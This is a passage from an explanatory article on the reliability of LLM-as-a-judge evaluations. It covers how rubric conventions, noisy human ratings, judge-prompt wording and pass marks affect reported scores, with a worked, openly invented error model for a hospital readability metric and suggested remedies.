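Noisy human ratings alone could produce this pattern, because rater errors lower the values in the second column but don't affect the first. The judges' mistakes are more informative. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the wrong answers that Jev was most confident about with the answers from the three LLM judges. The judges had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50.3% expected if the mistakes were independent. Larger models from the same three companies repeated nearly as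 many of these wrong answers.

### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

Among these shared mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch found cases where the judges seem to have applied the rubric as written and the raters seem to have followed an additional rule. The clearest case is grammar in the learners' essays. The rubric gives a 3 for "Some errors in grammar and usage", a 2 for "many" and a 4 for "minimal", but doesn't say how many errors each word covers. The raters had trained on essays by similar students, so they had a sense of what "some" means for a learner. The judges, who had only the rubric's words and a note that a 5 means "native-like facility", scored the essays one to two levels lower than the raters did.

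Most of that gap is a difference in strictness. Across all the criteria for these essays, the judges matched the human score exactly on 13% to 30% of ratings. If every judge's score were one level higher, they would match on 47% to 60%, about the same as the two human raters matched each other (51%). The shifted figures somewhat overstate the judges' agreement with humans, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the one-level shift using the same essays. A correlation wouldn't reveal the gap, just as it wouldn't reveal the effect of the strict wording in the invented example.

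The judges came closer on cohesion, matching 36% to 45% of ratings exactly, compared with 45% for a human rater. The level descriptions for cohesion name things a reader can point to, such as transitional words and repetitive links between sentences. To apply words like "some" and "many", a judge needs to know what is normal for the group, and a rubric can convey that only by describing the group or including scored examples. That could also be why examples helped GPT-4o score essays.

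Raters seem to apply some criteria differently depending on the set of conversations. The criterion for an interesting reply was identical in both sets, but raters gave replies the top level 59% of the time in conversations between personas and 35% of the time in conversations based on facts. The judges' average was close to the raters' for the fact-based conversations but 0.7 to 1.0 levels lower for the persona conversations. The raters may have compared each reply with the others they were reading, while a judge sees one reply at a time.

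Others look like habits for handling cases that the rubric's author never considered. One criterion is whether a reply uses the supplied fact well, but some conversations had no fact. The raters passed all 18 of these replies, perhaps because the replies had done nothing wrong. Jev failed 16 of them, and Gemini's explanation for one was that there was no fact to use. Both readings are reasonable, and one more sentence in the rubric would have made clear which to apply.

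Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test them by adding the missing rules. The judges read adapted rubrics, while the raters had each benchmark's own instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the rubrics with those instructions only for the learners' essays, so some conventions that look unwritten may have been in the raters' instructions. A general reluctance to give top marks, or shared training data, could also explain some of the errors.

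One exception is Decider, another classifier, made by Perplexity. Given the same text about the learners' essays, it matched the human scores 51.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as a human rater. It also passed 16 of the 18 replies that had no fact to use. Its published training data don't include the essays, so nobody knows how it came so close to the raters' standard, but a missing convention evidently doesn't prevent every judge from matching people. The direct test would be to give the other judges a few scored learner essays and see whether the one-level gap closes.

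### When the human raters disagree

A low correlation with human ratings can result from poor judging by the LLM or from unreliable human ratings. Huynh and colleagues grouped their chatbot answers by how many of the three experts had given the same overall score. GPT-4o's tau without examples was 0.792 when all three agreed, 0.559 when two did and 0.220 when none did. Disagreement may explain only part of this drop, since experts tend to agree on very good and very bad answers, which are also the easiest to rank. On the persuasive essays, disagreement between the raters made no clear difference.

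High raw agreement among raters can also be mostly due to chance. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people assessed how models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave the same answer 97% of the time on whether a step in the reasoning was present. But kappa was only 0.14, which means that chance alone would have produced about 96.5% agreement, presumably because nearly every step was present.

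The raters were no more reliable when scoring how thorough each step was. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a 0.16 correlation with the raters' consensus. We can conclude almost nothing about Claude from this, because even a perfect judge would have a low correlation with ratings this noisy. Claude's 97% agreement with the raters on whether a step was present is no better evidence in its favour.

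When the ratings are less noisy, it is possible to estimate how well a judge could do. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent. A judge that captured exactly what the two raters have in common would have a correlation with their average of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

and a third rater of the same quality would have a correlation of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

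For the learners' essays, r averaged 0.483 across the criteria, so the perfect judge would reach about 0.81 and a third rater about 0.56. Jev reached 0.481, so it ranked essays somewhat worse than another person would have, though comparing it with 1 would make the gap look much larger. Mukherjee and colleagues make this comparison directly by holding out one rater and measuring both that rater and the judge against the average of two others.

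These formulas account only for random errors. If the raters share a mistake, they will agree closely with each other, and a judge that avoids the mistake will get a lower agreement score. One answer in Rao and Callison-Burch's data claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three human raters called the answer "entirely accurate" and the third called it "mostly accurate". All five judges rated it "partially accurate", and Gemini's explanation identified the false claim.

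Human ratings can also measure something other than the criterion they are named for. In the same study, human correctness scores for the assistant replies correlated at 0.94 with human scores for overall helpfulness. A judge that checked only the facts could therefore agree poorly with the human correctness scores, while one that rewarded pleasant, useful replies could agree well without checking any facts.

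Raters may also disagree because they understand the criterion differently. If two people judge the sentences about fields and rings by their form and give them a 5, while two others judge them by whether a ten-year-old could understand them and give them a 1, the average is 3, which is wrong under both definitions. Adding raters would only make that average more precise, so the evaluator has to choose a definition and collect the ratings again.

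## User-defined metrics in practice and the error they add to a reported score

Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, a tool for grading the output of language models, accepts a single sentence as a complete metric, such as "Is not apologetic and provides a clear, concise answer". Another user who wanted the same thing might type "Gives a clear, short answer without apologising" and get a different average score. The usual margin of error omits that difference because it covers only the variation that comes from the choice of texts. In the invented example below, including the difference makes the margin more than four times as wide, and scoring more texts hardly narrows the wider margin.

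### What the tools leave to the user

In Promptfoo, the judge reads the user's criterion and the answer, then returns a reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail verdict. Unless the user describes the score levels, what a 0.6 means depends on the judge. If the user doesn't choose a judge, the default depends on which company's API key Promptfoo finds, so when two colleagues run the same file, one could get scores from GPT-5 and the other from Claude Sonnet 5.

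By default, an answer passes if the judge's verdict is a pass, even if its score is 0. If the judge returns only a score, any score above 0 passes. A user who asks for partial credit and forgets to set a threshold will therefore pass answers that are mostly wrong.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* explains how to build a metric in its NeMo Evaluator software. The user writes a name, a description, a prompt, and either a scale or a set of labelled levels. NVIDIA recommends labelled levels for most tasks, because one judge may give a 7 where another gives a 5. Its sentiment example has three levels, which it describes as a negative tone, neutral and a positive tone. These descriptions mostly repeat the labels, so a judge could rate a review of a veterinary clinic as negative because the writer is grieving or positive because the writer praises the staff.

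Another of NVIDIA's examples defines "acceptable" as partially correct in its level descriptions, but the prompt lists only the four labels. Unless the software sends the descriptions to the judge some other way, the judge never receives them. Anyone who copies the example should check the final prompt before trusting the scores.

On EvalAP, a French government platform, users only have to supply a prompt, according to EvalAP's *Use Your Own Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Prompt*. In its example, an answer gets a 1 only if it is both polite and professional. The results page shows this number under a name the user also chooses, "Politeness Score", so a polite but unprofessional answer, such as one full of slang, could get a 0 for politeness.

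By default, NVIDIA's software reports the number of scores and their average, minimum and maximum. Users can also request the standard deviation, but that only measures how much scores vary between texts under one wording.

### How people write criteria

People who look at the same outputs can write opposite criteria. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 patients' messages and a hospital chatbot's replies, and asked them to list how the chatbot should behave. Two valued small talk, such as sympathy for a sick patient, because it showed empathy, while a third wanted the chatbot to skip it and get to the point. The participants also found it easier to spot a bad reply than to say what was wrong with it. One objected to the phrase "it sucks" in a reply but hesitated over how to turn the objection into a rule.

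Criteria also change while people are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Nine practitioners built checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Two of them first rejected every output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often the model included other entries, they wanted to accept outputs in which most of the entries were proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

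In the same study, every participant had a rule against hashtags, but they understood it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it was right for only one.

More grading time might not have settled the criteria, since the participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar changes and asks whether people are working out what they want or fitting their criteria to particular outputs. If they are fitting their criteria to outputs, a rule loosened to suit one model may not suit another that the evaluator scores later.

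Tools can help people write better criteria, though it's hard to measure how much. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) studied how 15 employees of one company refined criteria for a judge. The employees often made their criteria more specific, but some ended up with detailed instructions and others with general guidelines.

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in three groups wrote rubrics from scratch for advertisements and student speeches. All saw an overall score for their rubric, and one group could also click to see why it got that score and how to raise it. That group's final rubrics averaged 86.3 out of 100, against 79.7 and 78.4 for the others. An LLM gave these scores by the same standard it used for the feedback, so the group may partly have learned what raises the LLM's scores. A simpler LLM scorer also rated that group's rubrics highest, but no human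 expert rated them.

Bai and colleagues also had six people write a rubric, use it on a real text and then revise it. The participants returned to their rubrics 1.9 times on average. One noticed that the feedback on "organization" also addressed grammar, and narrowed the criterion to structure. Such an overlap would be hard to find without applying the rubric to a text.

### Three lines that made a judge harsher

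Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post from the University of Idaho, tested a much smaller change. Four models had labelled the sentiment of 400 texts and explained their labels. GPT-OSS 120B then rated the explanations on nine criteria, and most of its average scores were above 4 out of 5. Overton thought this was too generous and added three lines that told the judge to be harsh but fair. The definitions and level descriptions stayed the same. Here are the average scores for two of the criteria:

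| Explanations written by | Fluency, original | Fluency, harsh | Coherence, original | Coherence, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.84 | 4.31 |
| GPT-OSS | 4.65 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 3.63 |
| Phi 4 | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.87 | 4.41 |

For fluency, all four averages fell by about 0.2 and the models stayed in the same order. For coherence, three of the averages fell by 0.39 to 0.53, while GPT-OSS's average fell by 1.23, which moved it from third place to last.

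Overton suggests that GPT-OSS, as the judge, rated its own explanations more harshly than the others. The remaining criteria don't support this, since GPT-OSS's averages on them fell by at most 0.24, about as much as the others' did. It seems more likely that its explanations had a feature, such as abrupt jumps between sentences, that the judge didn't penalize until it was told to be harsh.

Overton prefers the harsh prompt because it spreads the scores out more. But a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate, and there were no human ratings to check the scores against. There was also no rerun of the original prompt to measure noise, although noise alone is unlikely to move an average over 400 texts by more than a point. It is debatable whether the three lines changed the meaning of the criterion, since they left the definition of coherence alone but told the judge whether to score higher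 or lower when in doubt. A reader who saw only "coherence: 4.86" or "coherence: 3.63" could not tell which instruction the judge had received.

### The error of an average score

To include wording in the margin of error, we can treat the evaluator's wording as one draw from all the wordings that the evaluator would accept as meaning the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this with generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides the variation in scores among its sources. For a single judge, a simplified version of the model is

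$$Y_{ivj} = \mu + T_i + W_v + (TW)_{iv} + e_{ivj}$$

Here Y is the score of text i under wording v on run j, and μ is the average over all such texts and acceptable wordings. T is how far text i scores above or below that average. W is how much the wording raises or lowers every score, TW is the wording's additional effect on text i, and e is noise from rerunning the judge.

Suppose the evaluator scores n texts under each of k wordings, and runs each combination r times. The average then contains n text effects, k wording effects, nk text-by-wording effects and nkr bits of noise. If the effects are independent, averaging m of them divides their variance by m, so

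$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{TW}^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nkr}$$

The first term doesn't contain n, so scoring more texts can't shrink it.

In an invented example, a hospital has an LLM judge rate the readability of 500 leaflets from 1 to 5, once each. The standard deviations are 0.2 for wording, 0.9 for leaflets, 0.4 for the interaction between leaflet and wording, and 0.3 for reruns. With one wording, the variance of the mean score is 0.04 + 0.00162 + 0.00032 + 0.00018 = 0.04212, so the standard error is 0.205. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of n, includes only the last three terms and gives 0.046.

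| Design | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 leaflets, wording ignored | 0.046 | ±0.09 |
| 500 leaflets, one wording | 0.205 | ±0.40 |
| 500 leaflets, one wording, ten runs | 0.205 | ±0.40 |
| 5,000 leaflets, one wording | 0.201 | ±0.39 |
| 500 leaflets, five wordings | 0.099 | ±0.19 |

The hospital would report its average with a margin of ±0.09 and expect the interval to contain μ 95% of the time, but the interval would contain it only about 34% of the time. With 5,000 leaflets, this drops to 11%, because the interval narrows around an average that the wording has shifted.

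Messing saw a smaller decline of the same kind with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt were checked against the average over three judges and five prompts. They contained that average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Part of that error comes from the choice of judge, so the result doesn't show how much wording contributes by itself.

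In some evaluations, the wording effect is small. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score to prompt wording and 43.8% to the choice of judge. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that prompts added little variance compared with other sources.

The AILuminate figure understates the effect of wording for someone with only one judge. A further 12.4% of the variance came from wordings that affected the three judges differently, and with a single judge this is part of the wording effect. Wording also had little room to change the benchmark's scores, since 94% of the answers were safe. It can change scores more when the criterion is vague and the scale has five points. Overton's three lines lowered the fluency averages by about 0.2, the same size as the standard deviation in the hospital example, but that is one deliberately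 strict edit and doesn't represent paraphrases in general.

### What reruns capture

A judge can look precise if an evaluator only reruns it. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 items ten times on each of four metrics. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals reflect only the last term of the formula, because the texts and the wording were the same every time.

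Dalerci and colleagues had three judges score the same items and found that the standard deviation between judges was two to four times that between reruns. For faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the text supplied with it, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. That gap is about five times the width of the metric's rerun interval.

The judges seem to have understood faithfulness differently. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the supplied text stated the causal link outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. One more sentence in the criterion could have specified the correct reading. A paraphrase of the criterion that included the word "explicitly" might therefore have moved a judge's scores by far more than the rerun interval suggests. The team tested sensitivity to prompts by varying the instructions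 for the models that wrote the summaries, but did not vary the judge's instructions.

Bai and colleagues' judge was also consistent without being especially accurate. Across five runs on 640 essays, its total scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, but their agreement with expert scores was 0.68 (quadratic-weighted kappa). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that judges were precise but erred in different ways, and concluded that repeating the scoring makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

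Rerunning a judge doesn't measure its noise if the repeated requests return saved responses. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of how finely judges can tell systems apart, 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a copy of the earlier response because the service that passed requests to the models was storing the answers. An evaluator who didn't notice would have concluded that the judges had no rerun noise. Evaluators can detect the problem by checking that each response has its own identifier.

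### Comparing two systems

Many evaluators only want to know which of two systems is better, and a change in wording that shifts every score equally doesn't affect that comparison. If one wording lowers every score by 0.2, both systems' averages fall by 0.2 and the difference between them stays the same. GPT-OSS led Gemma 3 on fluency by 0.13 under Overton's original prompt and by 0.18 under the harsh one, so the wording didn't change which system scored higher.

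A wording that affects the two systems differently is another matter. GPT-OSS led Gemma 3 on coherence by 0.02 under the original prompt and trailed it by 0.68 under the harsh one. If each system has its own reaction to each wording, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>SW</sub>, the variance of the difference between two systems includes

$$\frac{2\sigma_{SW}^2}{k}$$

which again doesn't depend on the number of texts. Suppose σ<sub>SW</sub> is only 0.05. With one wording and unlimited texts, the 95% margin on the difference is still 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0025) = 0.14 points. With five wordings it is 0.06.

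Anand derives the same result for judges that react differently to different systems. With one judge, the smallest reliably detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the set of questions. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, so those thresholds are higher than they would be with a well-chosen panel.

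Asking judges to choose between two answers removed almost all of the effect, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand didn't reword the prompts, so it's unclear whether choosing between answers would also remove most of the system-by-wording effect.

### Pass marks

When a metric has a fixed pass mark, a small shift in the average score can greatly change the share of texts that pass. Suppose the judge gives the hospital's 500 leaflets 100 fives, 200 fours, 150 threes and 50 twos, and a leaflet needs a 4 to pass. If a stricter wording takes one point off 100 of the leaflets that scored 4, the average falls only from 3.7 to 3.5, but the pass rate falls from 60% to 40%.

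| Leaflets that lose a point | Average score | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 60% |
| 100 of the fives | 3.5 | 60% |
| A fifth of the leaflets at every score | 3.5 | 52% |
| 100 of the fours | 3.5 | 40% |

The average falls by 0.2 in the last three rows, but the pass rate falls by between 0 and 20 points. A report that uses a pass mark should therefore include the number of texts that score just above and just below it.

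The same thing happens when a whole system has to pass. Suppose a company releases a chatbot only if its average score is at least 4.0, and the chatbot's average over all acceptable wordings is 4.1. With the standard errors from the hospital example, the chatbot would fail 31% of the time with one wording and 16% with five. Someone who ignored the effect of wording would put the risk at 1% to 2%.

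Verdicts on single texts are even less reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that rerun noise alone gives a single score a 95% margin of ±1.2 points, while the average scores of closely matched answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests for chatbots, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. Criteria that put accuracy first raised that share by another 6.7 percentage points but hardly affected the overall score.

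A pass mark also causes problems when someone edits the judge's prompt between two evaluations. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by switching a judge to a stricter prompt that tells it to pick the lower of two scores when it can't decide. The system being tested stays the same, but more of its answers would fail, and a team that didn't know about the edit would look for a fault in the system.

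### Does a fixed definition have any wording variance?

An evaluator could object that the hospital chose one prompt, and its metric is the score that this judge gives with that prompt. On this view there is no sample of wordings, so the first term of the formula is zero and 0.046 is the right standard error. Messing treats the choice of judge similarly, because people usually pick a judge deliberately and don't want to generalise to every other model.

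The objection is right for some purposes. If the hospital uses the same judge and prompt to compare this year's leaflets with last year's, a shift that affects every leaflet equally cancels out. A precise definition can also make scores somewhat steadier, as Choi and colleagues found, but it doesn't eliminate the first term.

When a hospital announces that its leaflets have a readability of 4.1, readers will take this as a fact about the leaflets, so the wording of the judge's prompt can add error to the score even though the hospital defined the metric. If a colleague rewrites the prompt and the hospital would accept the new version as the same metric, the score it would have produced is part of the uncertainty. If the hospital rejects the new version because it changes the meaning, it is a different criterion and its score isn't an error. If the hospital objects only because the new score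 is lower, its reported score partly reflects its choice of words as well as the leaflets.

The choice of which wordings to include is important because it can change the measured effect of wording. Messing gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Across four prompts, the model's accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between prompts explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter by mistake, so many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer.

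A prompt that rewards the hospital chatbot's small talk and one that penalises it don't belong in the same sample of wordings either.

### Ways to reduce the error

Howcroft and colleagues advise publishing the exact question put to raters. This applies to judge prompts too, although publishing a prompt doesn't make the score more precise. Readers also need the judge's exact version, the scale and the rule for passing, since a tool may have set these by default. Papers often omit basic information. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

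Choosing the prompt before scoring also prevents the hospital from inflating its score by picking the most favorable wording. Suppose it tries five wordings and reports the one with the highest average. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so with a wording standard deviation of 0.2, this adds about 0.23 points to the reported score. Choosing the wording that best matches experts is more defensible. A team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) did roughly this, trying prompts until the judge's rankings came closer to the team's own. If the team then measured agreement on the same outputs, the result would overstate agreement on new ones.

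Criteria drift is a reason not to finalize the prompt too early, because people often can't say what they want until they have read some outputs. The evaluator can grade a sample first, revise the criterion, and finalize it before scoring texts not used in the revision. Later changes are sometimes unavoidable, but they can be documented, as Han and Kim did in a published, dated list of every change to their plan and the reason for it. For example, they replaced one Google model because its outputs failed a format check, and gave another judge more reasoning after it failed a test of putting answers in the right order.

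Using several wordings is the only one of these remedies that shrinks the first term of the formula directly. It needn't cost more. Scoring all 500 leaflets under five wordings takes 2,500 requests and gives a standard error of 0.099. If the hospital instead splits the leaflets at random into five groups of 100 and uses a different wording for each group, it needs only 500 requests, and the variance is

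$$\frac{0.04}{5} + \frac{0.81 + 0.16 + 0.09}{500} = 0.0101$$

which gives a standard error of 0.101. The drawback is that individual leaflets from different groups are no longer comparable. When comparing two systems, both systems' answers to a question should go to the judge under the same wording.

The hospital can estimate the wording effect by scoring the same leaflets with every wording. Suppose the five averages are 4.1, 3.8, 4.3, 3.9 and 4.2. Their mean is 4.06 and their standard deviation is 0.21. Dividing 0.21² by 5, adding 0.9²/500 for the choice of leaflets and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.10. With so few wordings, the 95% margin is about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the hospital would report a score between 3.8 and 4.3. The estimate of 0.21 is rough, since five averages are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.6. The estimate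 also depends on who writes the wordings, because five light edits by one person will probably produce scores that vary less than those from five prompts that different people write from the same definition.

Human ratings can also correct for wording. Suppose people rate 100 other leaflets of the same kind using the hospital's definition, and the judge scores those leaflets with the hospital's prompt. The hospital can then subtract the average gap between judge and raters from its result. If the wording makes the judge 0.2 points too strict, the average gap includes that 0.2, so subtracting it removes the error. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction adds an error of 0.8/√100 = 0.08, and the total standard error is about 0.09, slightly lower than with five wordings. The corrected score is also on the raters' scale.

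The correction works only for the average and doesn't improve the ranking of individual leaflets. It also copies any mistake that the raters share, and comparing two systems requires human ratings for both. Labels can also show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) checked Claude Haiku 4.5 against answers with known contents. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

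People's standards can also change, which makes an old calibration unreliable. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted an LLM's scores to people's ratings of research ideas, then collected a second wave of ratings. Some ideas appeared in both waves, so the change in their ratings could be used to correct the rest. An evaluator who reports the same metric every year can do this by having people and the judge rescore the same few dozen texts each time. If only the judge's scores have changed, the judge or its prompt has changed. If people's ratings have changed too, the evaluator has to decide whether the old definition still describes what they care about.
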